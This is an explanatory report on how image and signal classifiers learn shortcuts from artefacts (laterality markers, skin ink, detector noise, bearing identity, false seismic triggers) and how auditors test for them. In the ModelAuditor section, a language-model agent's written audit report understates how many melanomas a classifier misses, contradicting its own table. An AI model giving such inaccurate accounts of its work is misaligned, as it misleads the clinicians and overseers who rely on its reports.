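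A small test set can produce an AUC some way from 0.5 by luck. For n₁ diseased and n₂ healthy images, all independent, the standard error of a guessing classifier's AUC is

SE = √( (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂) )

With 144 diseased images and thousands of healthy ones, this is about 0.024, so anything between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 is compatible with guessing.

### X-rays without lungs

Maguolo and Nanni used the retraining version. They combined 144 images from the public COVID-19 collection with images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive, CheXpert and the children's X-rays. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square over the centre. The largest square was 300 pixels a side, which would cover 69% of a square image. They then trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to identify which collection each image came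 from.

They divided the COVID-19 images into 11 groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the other ten. As far as the records allowed, they kept all images uploaded by the same doctor in one group, so that the network could not score well by recognising a familiar hospital. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing COVID-19 images from those in each of the other collections.

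| Black square | NIH | CheXpert | Children's X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, after cropping and evening out contrast | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for a well-known network that distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs in X-rays with the lungs visible, which was harder than identifying the source of an X-ray with the lungs removed.

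Despite the high AUCs, the network made some mistakes. With the largest square, it assigned 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images (61%) to the right collection, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four collections. Maguolo and Nanni attribute the high AUCs mainly to the network rarely mistaking other images for COVID-19 ones. After cropping and contrast correction, it recognised only 59 COVID-19 images, so the differences that these steps reduced had probably helped it.

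In a second experiment, meant to be a fairer test, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, with the lungs still covered, and tested it on the third. A fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. The result was 0.68 with the NIH archive held out, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with the children's X-rays. The CheXpert result is weak evidence of a leak, because that test set had only 33 images and guessing could produce anything from about 0.39 to 0.61.

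The 0.36 is below chance (0.5), and further from it than the 0.62. The network had learned what NIH and CheXpert images looked like and classified almost everything else as COVID-19, so the children's X-rays got higher COVID-19 scores than the real cases. An auditor who looked only for values above 0.5 would have missed this. Maguolo and Nanni concluded that the four collections differed so much that merging them into a fair test might be very hard.

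Their experiments covered the lungs in every run, so the comparison with whole images relies on other groups' networks and data. They also point out that the square hides irrelevant differences in the centre of the image as well as the lungs, so their figures are a minimum for how well a network could recognise the source. One study they cite avoided differences between sources by collecting its own data from both sick and healthy patients. Its ten networks reached an AUC of 0.80 on 110 test patients, well below the accuracies other groups reported from merged collections.

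Later researchers tested for particular leaks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers, called detectives, that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, its property leaks the label. This test revealed leaks through sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the properties tested. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a more general tool that surveys a collection before training and suggests images for a person to check. The paper also warns that adding data does not necessarily remove a shortcut.

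Developers can also do the reverse and show the classifier only the lungs. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, compared three ways of preparing more than 79,500 X-rays, over 8,500 of them from COVID-19 patients. The version that first isolated the lungs scored worst, with an average recall (the share of each class that the network finds) of 87.4%, but they considered it the most explainable. Its lower score may better reflect how well the network recognises disease. But isolating the lungs would not remove a leak such as sharpness, which affects the lungs as much as the background.

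### Swapping the letters on an X-ray

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know what information trained models used. They trained DenseNet-121, a network that several COVID-19 developers had chosen, on the merged dataset and tested it on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The model did very well on new images from the same sources as its training data but much worse on the Spanish ones. The Allen School's account says that accuracy fell by half. This probably means that the model's advantage over guessing halved, because halving the accuracy of an almost perfect classifier would leave it no better than a coin toss.

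The researchers checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models lost as much performance, so the size of the network did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, so the researchers counted only those infected patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The gap remained. It also appeared when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the merged dataset, even though the Spanish sick and healthy patients came from the same region.

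To find the shortcuts, researchers edited X-rays and re-ran the trained model on them. In one test, they swapped the laterality markers between the X-rays of a COVID-19 patient and a healthy patient. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of COVID-19. The sick patient's log odds fell by 5.63. The healthy patient's rose by 13.85, which multiplied the odds by e^13.85, or about a million.

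The researchers also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size, because any pasted patch might disturb a network. None lowered the sick patient's score as much as the marker did. For the healthy patient, the reported p-value of 0.005 implies that four random patches raised the score more than the marker. The marker clearly affected the scores, but randomly chosen parts of the image could affect them as much.

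The shoulders had a similar effect. They tended to reach the upper edge of the COVID-19 images and sat slightly lower in the healthy ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a healthy patient's image to the top corners, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700.

They also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images until another can't distinguish them from real images of a different class. It made healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the picture. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. Because the system changed real signs of disease and shortcuts together, this result does not show how much each contributed.

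DeGrave and colleagues show that testing at a new hospital, the usual safeguard against shortcuts, can miss some of them. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam both at the hospitals that supplied the training data and at new ones. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 at both, a model can use it and still pass the external test. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. They measured a loss of half the performance on images from Spain, but only inferred that shortcuts explained part of what remained. They could have estimated that part by covering the lungs in the Spanish images and re-running the model.

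The models they built were replicas, and the originals probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors had probably used such models rarely or never, since they mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed one of the original models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Violet ink on harmless moles

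In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how skin ink affected a melanoma classifier that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified skin photographs. They photographed 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, before and after marking the skin with a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

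| | Unmarked | Marked | Marked, then cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Benign moles reported as melanoma, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

This artefact probe uses a real artefact and compares the same moles with and without it, so differences between patients can't explain the result. Ink more than tripled the false alarms. Because the ink raised scores in general, the one extra melanoma detected is not evidence of better detection.

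The AUC fell by only 0.047 because it measures how well the scores rank the moles, and a rise in nearly all the scores leaves the ranking largely intact. But the manufacturer's threshold stays fixed, so many benign moles cross it. A buyer who saw only the AUC might have thought the problem minor, so auditors should report false alarms at the threshold that doctors will use.

Cropping left 3 false alarms, fewer than the 17 in the unmarked photographs, so it did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else in the surrounding skin may have misled the classifier, or the classifier may have worked better when the mole filled the frame. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained more ink around melanomas than around benign moles. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. They advise doctors to keep ink out of photographs meant for a classifier.

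Researchers don't always follow that advice. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs of ink-marked skin in its study of melanoma depth. It argues that ink was probably less of a problem there because every lesion was a melanoma that needed surgery. It also acknowledges a theoretical risk that surgeons mark more suspicious-looking melanomas differently. Covering the melanomas and retraining on the surrounding skin and ink would test for this directly.

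### What heat maps can prove

Many papers support their claims about shortcuts with a heat map, which colours the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with a method called Expected Gradients. It gives pixel i of image x the importance

φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x′ is a reference image, in this study a healthy X-ray from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The program blends the reference into the image under study and adds up how strongly each pixel changes the score along the way. A pixel that is equally bright in the image and in every reference gets zero importance, however much the model relies on it. Repeating the calculation with references from another dataset gave similar maps.

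A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not what it detected there. The maps made by DeGrave and colleagues sometimes highlighted the lungs, which could mean that the model had detected pneumonia or that it had responded to the sharpness of the picture there. A highlighted laterality marker is stronger evidence of a spurious trigger because the marker has no medical meaning, but the map still doesn't show how much the diagnosis would change without it. The researchers therefore tested the suspicious areas by editing them. In the skin study, too, the proof that ink caused false alarms came from the paired photographs, and the heat maps were only consistent with it.

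The choice of examples can also mislead. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems emerge only over many. A paper usually has room for only a few heat maps, and readers rarely know how its authors chose them.

### Is a black square a fair test?

Covering the lungs with a black square produces an image unlike any real X-ray. This matters little if the auditor retrains the network on covered images, because the new network learns to ignore the square. It matters more if the auditor re-runs a finished model that was never trained on such images. If that model's accuracy drops to chance, the square itself may have disrupted its predictions, so the drop doesn't show that the model depended on the lungs.

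If healthy and diseased images have identical squares, the model can't use the square to tell them apart, so a score above chance must come from another cue.

The black squares have to be identical, but resizing the images can make them differ. Maguolo and Nanni resized every image to 227 by 227 pixels before feeding it to the network. In a tall X-ray, this flattened the square into a rectangle, which revealed the image's original proportions and so hinted at its source. They suspected that the network could use these proportions, so they cropped the images to nearly square in their last run. The AUCs stayed above 0.92.

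The cue outside the removed region may also be medically relevant. A breathing tube, an enlarged heart or signs of old age can make a disease more likely, and a doctor might take them into account. If a classifier scores well on covered images, the auditor still has to identify the cue, for instance by swapping markers or testing each age group separately. The cue may be an artefact, or it may be information that the doctor already has and will count twice when also relying on the classifier's result.

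### An AI agent that alters the lighting

More recent audit tools automate the choice of tests. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which uses the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to plan an audit. The user describes where the classifier will be used, then two copies of the language model debate which changes to simulate and which measures to report. The program applies the changes to a sample of test images, 10% by default, and the language model writes a report. An audit takes under ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than half a dollar.

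The catalogue has 22 changes, including brightness, contrast, colour, blur, zoom, rotation and compression. These imitate different cameras and scanners fairly well. None of them adds a ruler, a laterality marker or ink, or removes the disease. One change erases a randomly placed rectangle, which may not cover the mole or the lungs. ModelAuditor therefore mostly tests whether correct answers stay correct when the equipment changes, and it could miss the shortcuts in the COVID-19 and melanoma studies.

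Kuhn and Buettner tried it on a melanoma classifier from a 2020 competition, giving the program a scenario in which rural clinics would photograph patients with smartphones. Modest changes in brightness lowered the share of melanomas detected from 59% to 47%. The classifier also did worse when the mole was small in the frame, and it was overconfident. On photographs from other hospitals, its AUC fell by more than 15%. They regard this as confirmation of these findings, but those photographs differed in lighting, framing and background together, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of them.

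The written report seriously understated how many melanomas the classifier would miss under typical clinic lighting. It put the figure at one in three, and the paper repeats this. The classifier detected 47% under that lighting, so it missed more than half, and it missed 41% even before the lighting changed. Anyone who uses a language model to write an audit should check the text against the audit's own table.

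Kuhn and Buettner also tested ModelAuditor's advice by retraining four networks on images with the changes it recommended. They compared these with networks trained on unaltered images or on images altered with AutoAugment, a standard set of changes. The table shows the results for one of the four, ResNet-50, on images from hospitals or clinics outside its training data.

| Images | Unaltered training | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
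|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (balanced accuracy) | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on slides with and without cancer. On X-rays, ModelAuditor's advantage over AutoAugment is within the margin of error for all four networks. On tissue slides, it is clear only for ResNet-50. The skin results favour ModelAuditor more, since its advice made none of the four networks worse, while AutoAugment made three worse. But the network designs date from 2014 to 2020, so these gains may not carry over to the medical models of 2026.

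### Where artefact tests fit in a medical audit

A hospital also has to decide which artefacts to test and what to do about a bad result. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for this, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. The procedure's five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In the third stage, "artifacts" means the documents, data and models that the auditor gathers, not sensor artefacts.

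1. In scoping, the auditor writes down what the classifier is for and what harm it could do.
2. In mapping, the auditor lists what could go wrong and ranks the risks by severity, frequency and how easily staff would notice. Ink, markers and scanner changes belong on this list.
3. In artifact collection, the auditor obtains the model, test data, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data.
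4. In testing, the auditor reviews known errors, compares subgroups of patients and images, and tries inputs chosen to make the model fail.
5. In reflection, developers and hospital staff decide whether to retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it.

One way to test for artefacts is to compare a classifier's performance on images that already contain an artefact with its performance on images that don't. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet.

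The other way is to alter the images. Liu and colleagues call this adversarial testing and cite DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps as an example. Re-running a model on covered images would also count. A hospital can run either test on a product it can only query, as long as the manufacturer lets it submit its own images.

Liu and colleagues count it as an error when a classifier gives the right answer for a clearly wrong reason, because this makes future mistakes likely. Under this definition, a manufacturer can't dismiss a failed removal test by pointing to high accuracy.

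The framework is weaker at detecting leaks in training data. Liu and colleagues give access to the complete training data a low priority, partly because the data is commercially valuable and partly because errors on it are a poor guide to errors in use. Without that data, an auditor can't retrain a network on the image backgrounds. A good description of the data would have shown that all COVID-19 images came from one source, but not how easily a network could recognise that source. A manufacturer could run the retraining test itself and give the hospital the result.

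Some remedies take little effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals standardise the position of laterality markers, remove them, or add them digitally. These changes would fix only one shortcut, as the Allen School researchers' shoulder test shows.

### What the EU and US rules require

Kuhn and Buettner write that the EU's AI Act and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, now mandate systematic audits of high-risk medical AI. The documents they cite don't support this. For the EU they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which was not yet law, and for the US a 2021 FDA action plan, which sets out what the agency intends to do.

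Article 15 of the final AI Act requires resilience but does not name artefact or removal tests or set a pass mark. A manufacturer could reasonably use either test as evidence, but doesn't have to. Medical devices that need approval from an outside body fall under Annex I, so the duty applies to them from the later start date of 2 August 2028, set by the 2026 Omnibus amendments.

FDA guidance documents generally contain recommendations that do not bind manufacturers. In the passage that Liu and colleagues quote from its guidance on device approval, the agency asks for a description of the disease and the patients a device is meant for. That description helps an auditor decide which images to test, but the passage does not cover ink, markers or scanners, so a hospital that wants tests for them will have to request them. The melanoma classifier already had European approval, under the rules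 of the time, when Winkler and colleagues found that violet pen marks raised its false alarms from 17 to 58.

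## Diffraction and vibration classifiers that learn the instrument

Engineers use neural networks to inspect metals and monitor machines. A network can give accurate answers about an alloy from the noise of the X-ray detector, or about a bearing from the way a particular motor vibrates. In 2026, researchers at Case Western Reserve University found a network that relied on detector noise. An older collection of bearing recordings from the same university makes it hard to detect networks that rely on a particular motor's vibration.

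### What a diffraction peak is

The atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers. X-rays that scatter from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d · sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. At these angles the detector records a sharp rise in intensity, called a diffraction peak or Bragg reflection. The peak appears at 2θ from the original beam direction.

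Ti–6Al–4V, a common titanium alloy, contains two crystal arrangements, or phases, called α and β. One set of β layers is about 2.28 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and one set of α layers about 2.24. At a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, their peaks appear at roughly 39.5° and 40.2°. According to *SPEAR* (2026), the widths of the peaks reflect disorder in the crystal, and their relative heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. An engineer can estimate the proportion of β by comparing the strengths of the β and α peaks. The background between the peaks comes partly from the sample and partly from the instrument.

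### Two accurate networks, one of them using noise

In a study published in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues compared two networks that estimate the proportions of α and β in Ti–6Al–4V, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. The networks estimate a quantity rather than choose a category, but they can learn the same shortcuts as a classifier.

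The first network, IE, was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The second, ISE, was trained on ImageNet and then on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers finished training both on 250 measured patterns. Both networks did well in conventional accuracy tests, but attention heat maps and robustness tests showed that IE used background texture and pixel noise, while ISE used the Bragg reflections.

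Radar Digital gives neither network's score and does not describe the robustness tests, so the size of the effect is unclear. An earlier study of the same alloy, *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V Using Computer Vision*, indicates how accurate such networks can be. Its networks trained on 3,008 measured patterns. On 1,100 patterns from another data set, a well-tuned network had a mean squared error of 0.00026, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points in the proportion of β.

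Even an error that small would be unimpressive if the proportion of β in the test patterns varied by only about 1.6 points around its average, because a program that always gave the average would do equally well. An auditor should compare the error with the spread of the true values. The "true" values in the earlier study came from conventional analysis of the patterns, so a network could have learned that method's mistakes.

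Noise could reveal the proportion of β in several ways. As Ti–6Al–4V heats up, more of it turns into β and its atoms vibrate more, which raises the background. In patterns recorded during heating, a network could therefore estimate β from the background alone. Exposure time could have a similar effect if the researchers exposed some samples for longer, because longer exposures produce smoother patterns. These are guesses about IE, but an auditor could check both against the laboratory's records.

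The simulated patterns probably helped ISE because a simulation calculates the peaks from the crystal structure, so only the peaks predict the proportion of β unless the programmer also links the noise to it. But ISE also had more training than IE, and that alone might have changed what it learned. A third network, trained on the same simulated patterns with their labels shuffled, would help separate the two explanations.

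A direct test is to exchange backgrounds. For example, the auditor could combine the peaks from the pattern of a sample containing 4% β with the background from one containing 12%. A network that uses only peaks should still predict 4%, and one that uses only the background should predict 12%. An output of 10% would mean that the background accounts for three quarters of the difference. To separate peaks from background, the auditor has to fit a curve, which can leave traces of its own. Exchanging backgrounds between two samples with the same proportion of β would show how much those traces affect the output.

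### Tracing an answer to parts of a curve

A diffraction pattern or a vibration recording is often a single curve, and an attribution method assigns each point on the curve a share of the network's output. Integrated Gradients works like Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays, but it compares the curve with a single reference.

The shares add up to the difference in output between the curve and the reference, so an auditor can compare the total inside the peaks with the total for the background.

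Adding up the contributions matters because a coloured map shows them point by point, which can mislead. In a pattern of 2,000 points with 100 in peaks, suppose each peak point contributes 0.004 and each background point 0.0005. Each peak point looks eight times as important on the map, but the background contributes 0.95 in total and the peaks 0.4.

*Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) used Integrated Gradients to check a network that identifies crystal types. It averaged the attributions over correctly classified patterns, found that they followed the characteristic peaks, and took this as a sign that the network had not learned artefacts of the dataset. This evidence is weak for two reasons. The average leaves out misclassified patterns, where an artefact is most likely to have played a part. Also, if the reference is a blank pattern,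 as is common, Integrated Gradients multiplies each point's effect on the output by the point's height, so even a network that gave every point equal weight would produce a map that was tallest at the peaks. The auditor should compare the map with one from an untrained network.

*SPEAR* notes that many peaks can shift together when a sample's composition changes, making it hard to tell which peak drives a material's property and which merely moves along with it. Suppose two peaks always have equal heights h₁ and h₂ in the data. The formulas 2h₁, 2h₂ and h₁ + h₂ then give identical answers but different attribution maps. If a background ripple takes the place of the second peak, nothing in the training data favours the formula that ignores the ripple. Retraining could switch the network from one formula to another without changing its accuracy, so the auditor would have to repeat the attribution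 after every update.

A map may also describe a different network from the one in use. *Interpretable, calibrated neural networks for analysis and understanding of inelastic neutron scattering* (2020) trained networks to decide which of two structures produced a neutron measurement. The more accurate network coped with experimental noise but was hard to interpret. A simpler one gave a readable map, but only after the researchers subtracted the background and passed the data through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. That map doesn't show how the more accurate network handled the noise. To find out whether an artefact affects a product, an auditor has to run that product on data that still contains the artefact.

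### Varying the instrument in training

Developers can make a classifier less likely to rely on clues from the instrument by varying the instrument's settings during training. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) lists the simulation settings for XDecomposer, a network that separates the pattern of a mixture into its phases. The detector was between 300 and 600 mm from the sample, the slit half-height was 3 to 8 mm, and the zero shift, which moves every peak by the same amount, was up to 0.20. The simulated patterns also had a smoothly varying background and noise at a ratio of 0.02. An auditor can compare these settings with those of the instrument in the factory. If the factory's detector were 700 mm from the sample, it would be outside the simulated range, and good results on simulated patterns would be weak evidence of how the network behaves on that instrument.

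The variation has to be the same for every class. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network to tell two battery materials apart in an electron microscope. It added random noise to the simulated patterns and cropped them at random to imitate different magnifications and misalignment. One material had fewer simulated orientations, so the researchers made 30 altered copies of each of its orientations to balance the numbers. If developers balancing classes this way added noise to only one material's patterns, the noise would identify that material.

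The same network had a third class for amorphous material, which has no regular crystal layers. The researchers simulated this class from an image of the direct beam alone. A hole in the sample also lets the beam straight through, so the network might well report a hole as amorphous material. Recording data from a few real holes would be an easy way to test for this.

Another approach is to reduce the noise in the input. *Deep neural networks for classifying complex features in diffraction images* (2019) describes a correlation map that makes a network more resistant to very noisy data. The map compares the brightness of pairs of points, so noise that is independent from pixel to pixel largely averages out. Errors from a faulty row of pixels would remain, because they occur together. The paper also describes its networks as insusceptible to typical artefacts, but an auditor would want a false-alarm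 rate for each kind of artefact to support that claim.

An auditor can look for instrument effects before anyone trains a classifier. Lab Manager's *JAIST Researchers Use Deep Learning to Unlock X-ray Diffraction Secrets* describes how researchers at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology used an autoencoder to reduce 150 diffraction patterns of magnetic alloys to points on a plane, where similar patterns form groups. They were studying the alloys, but an auditor could colour such points by instrument or date. If the groups match the instruments instead of the materials, a classifier could probably learn to recognise the instruments too.

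### Recognising a bearing instead of its fault

A ball bearing supports a rotating shaft. Its balls roll between an inner ring, fixed to the shaft, and an outer ring, fixed to the housing. If one ring has a pit, each passing ball causes a small impact, which a vibration sensor on the housing can detect. For N balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the number of impacts a second is

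outer ring: (N/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ)

inner ring: (N/2) · f · (1 + (d/D) · cos φ)

where f is the number of shaft turns a second and φ is the angle at which the balls press on the rings. With nine balls, d/D = 0.203, φ = 0 and 1,797 turns a minute, a pit in the outer ring causes about 107 impacts a second and one in the inner ring about 162. These rates are the same on any machine with this type of bearing at this speed. Each impact also makes the housing ring like a struck bell, and the pitch depends on the machine, the fit of the bearing and the position of the sensor. A classifier can learn the pitch instead of the rate.

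The Case Western Reserve bearing dataset, a standard benchmark, makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned the fault or the individual bearing. Engineers used electric sparks to make pits of three sizes (0.18, 0.36 and 0.53 mm) in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, then recorded the motor at four loads. Many papers define ten classes, one for each of the nine combinations of size and location and one for a healthy bearing. Each faulty class consists of recordings of a single bearing. Developers cut the recordings into short windows and divide these at random, so windows from the same bearing end up in both the training and the test data. Hendriks and colleagues criticised this practice in 2022.

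Papers often report accuracies close to 100% on this benchmark. A classifier that recognised the ten bearings without using any features of the faults would also score 100%. Training on three loads and testing on the fourth doesn't solve the problem, because the same bearings appear in both the training and test data.

A split by bearing puts all recordings of a bearing in either the training or the test data. This is impossible with ten classes, because each faulty class would be missing from one of the two. Developers can instead have the classifier predict only the fault's location. They might train on the smallest and largest pits and test on the middle size. A classifier that merely recognised bearings would have to guess among three locations and would get about a third right. A real fault detector should do much better, though it might lose some accuracy because the pit size is new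 to it.

Even this split can't measure false alarms properly, because the healthy recordings come from a single set-up. By the rule that Carter and Woolson give for drug trials, if a classifier raises no false alarm on one healthy bearing, an auditor can conclude only that it would raise false alarms on fewer than 95% of healthy bearings. To bring that limit below 5%, the auditor would need 59 healthy bearings without a false alarm, however many hours of recording each one supplied.

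### An invented example with two sensors

Suppose a factory has two vibration sensors, A and B. By chance, every faulty recording comes from A and every healthy one from B. Sensor A has a faint electrical hum. Let u be the strength of the hum, which averages 1 on A and 0 on B with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let v be the strength of the impacts, which averages 1 on faulty bearings and 0 on healthy ones with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both vary independently around these averages and follow a normal distribution.

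The best linear classifier weights each feature by the difference between its averages divided by its variance. That gives the hum a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and the impacts a weight of 1/0.25 = 4:

score = 100u + 4v, with the threshold at 52

On a random split, this classifier is more than 99.9999% accurate. One that used only the impacts would be 84% accurate, so a developer comparing accuracies would choose the classifier that uses the hum. The table shows that classifier's average scores when an auditor changes the conditions.

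| Test | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty bearing, sensor A | 104 | Correct alarm |
| Healthy bearing, sensor B | 0 | Correctly silent |
| Healthy bearing, sensor A | 100 | False alarm |
| Faulty bearing, sensor B | 4 | Missed fault |
| Machine off, sensor A | 100 | False alarm |
| Machine off, sensor B | 0 | Correctly silent |
| Computer-generated noise without hum | 0 | Correctly silent |

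Swapping the sensors makes the classifier wrong almost every time. The auditor needs new recordings to discover this, because every faulty recording came from sensor A, and holding out that sensor would leave none in the training data.

### What each test misses

Attribution needs no new recordings, but in this example the result depends on the reference. The hum accounts for 100 of the 104 points in a faulty bearing's score when the reference is a healthy bearing on sensor B, but for none when the reference is a healthy bearing on sensor A, because both recordings then contain the hum. The auditor should therefore use references from every sensor. A map of the raw vibration curve might still show little, since the hum and the impacts occur at the same time. Converting the curve to frequencies first would separate them if their frequencies differ.

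Splitting the data by device tests whether the classifier stays accurate on equipment absent from its training data. It doesn't reveal reliance on clues that all the devices share, such as the marks that sparks leave on artificially damaged bearings. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a device, because two bearings in the same motor share a housing, and two motors may share a sensor. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, because a new machine may be noisier. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by recording healthy and faulty bearings on both sensors, as in the first four rows of the table. If noise is the problem, accuracy falls on the noisy sensor whichever sensor recorded the faults in training.

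Noise-only input is the easiest of the three tests to run on a machine that engineers can switch off. It exposes the hum only if the noise comes from sensor A, so the auditor should record noise from every sensor rather than rely on computer-generated noise. It can't reveal an artefact that occurs only while the machine runs, such as the rattle of a loose bracket. The test also has no right answer for networks like IE and ISE, which must give some proportion of β even for a pattern without peaks. Exchanging the backgrounds of real patterns is a better test for those networks.

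## Earthquake alerts and bridge monitoring under false vibration and sensor faults

An earthquake alert system detects an earthquake near its source and warns people farther away before the strong shaking reaches them, so it has only seconds to rule out a false vibration. A bridge monitor looks for lasting changes in how the bridge vibrates. It can wait days for more data, but a sensor fault can last as long as a crack. Both systems compare several sensors to reject artefacts, which works well when an artefact affects one sensor but poorly when it affects many at once.

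### Why an alert rests on a few seconds of data

An earthquake's P wave travels at roughly 6 km a second and seldom does damage. Its S wave travels at about 3.5 km a second and shakes the ground harder. A sensor near the source can detect the P wave and send an alert that outruns the S wave, except in a blind zone around the source, where the S wave arrives first. Each extra second spent checking the signal before sending the alert increases the zone's radius by about 3.5 km.

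Earthquake alerts leave little time to check for false triggers. In April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck off the Turkish coast. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's system, which uses phones as sensors, detected the earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and sent the first alert 0.43 seconds later. Google's earlier account, *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), put the first alert at 8.0 seconds. Istanbul, 75 km away, got its alert about five seconds before the shaking, so another five seconds of checking would have used up the city's whole warning.

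Alert systems based on seismometers often start with a simple trigger that compares the average size of the vibration over the last second or so with the average over a much longer period, so it responds to any sudden vibration. *Machine Learning Seismic Wave Discrimination* (Li, Meier and colleagues, 2018) lists traffic, industry, lightning and device malfunction among the causes of false triggers. A lorry shakes the ground directly, while thunder is a pressure wave in the air that shakes the ground and buildings. A faulty instrument's reading may jump to a new level and back, producing a box-shaped signal.

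Calibration pulses may also cause false triggers. To check a seismometer, an operator can send a current through a coil that pushes the instrument's internal mass. The output then starts as abruptly as it would for a P wave. An alert system can ignore these pulses if it has the calibration schedule.

Requiring detections at several stations removes most false triggers but not all. *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (Meier, Ross and colleagues, 2019) says that ShakeAlert, the US West Coast alert system, needed detections at four or more sites and still declared false earthquakes several times a year.

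### Classifiers trained on earthquakes and noise

Li et al. and Meier et al. tried to reject false triggers at each station with machine learning. Their results are seven or eight years old but include unusually detailed error counts.

Li and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on P waves. They then trained a random forest on both P waves and noise, using as input the internal measurements of the network's critic, the half that tells real waves from generated ones. The random forest recognised 99.2% of the P waves and 98.4% of the noise. The critic alone recognised 81% of the P waves and only 36% of the noise. It was trained without real noise, so it had learned to tell real P waves from generated ones but not from noise such as a lorry's vibration.

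They divided the recordings at random, so recordings of the same earthquake could fall into both the training and the test data. Meier and colleagues kept all recordings of each earthquake in one set or the other. The best of their five classifiers for telling earthquakes from noise, a convolutional network, used about three seconds of signal. It wrongly accepted 356 of some 75,000 noise recordings (0.48%) and rejected 504 of about as many earthquake recordings (0.67%). Most of the 356 were waves from distant earthquakes, too weak to need an alert. Some of the 504 were mislabelled, and the network was right to reject them.

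Meier and colleagues expected such a network to make one or two false detections a day in southern California. They applied its error rate to the 184 triggers a day that an older classifier had treated as possible earthquakes, but in use the network would have to judge every trigger. The 946,000 noise recordings, collected over 941 days, amount to about 1,005 a day. The network's error rate was about the same on the recordings the older classifier had dismissed, so five false detections a day is a better estimate.

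The data may also contain a shortcut. About 70% of the earthquake recordings came from Japan, but all the noise came from southern California. A network that recognised Japanese instruments could label those recordings as earthquakes without using the seismic waves. The tested network missed 0.34% of the Japanese earthquake recordings and 1.45% of the Californian ones, which would fit partial reliance on the instrument. Meier and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as cleaner Japanese data, and acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms in Japan because they had no Japanese noise. Li and colleagues' data had the same imbalance.

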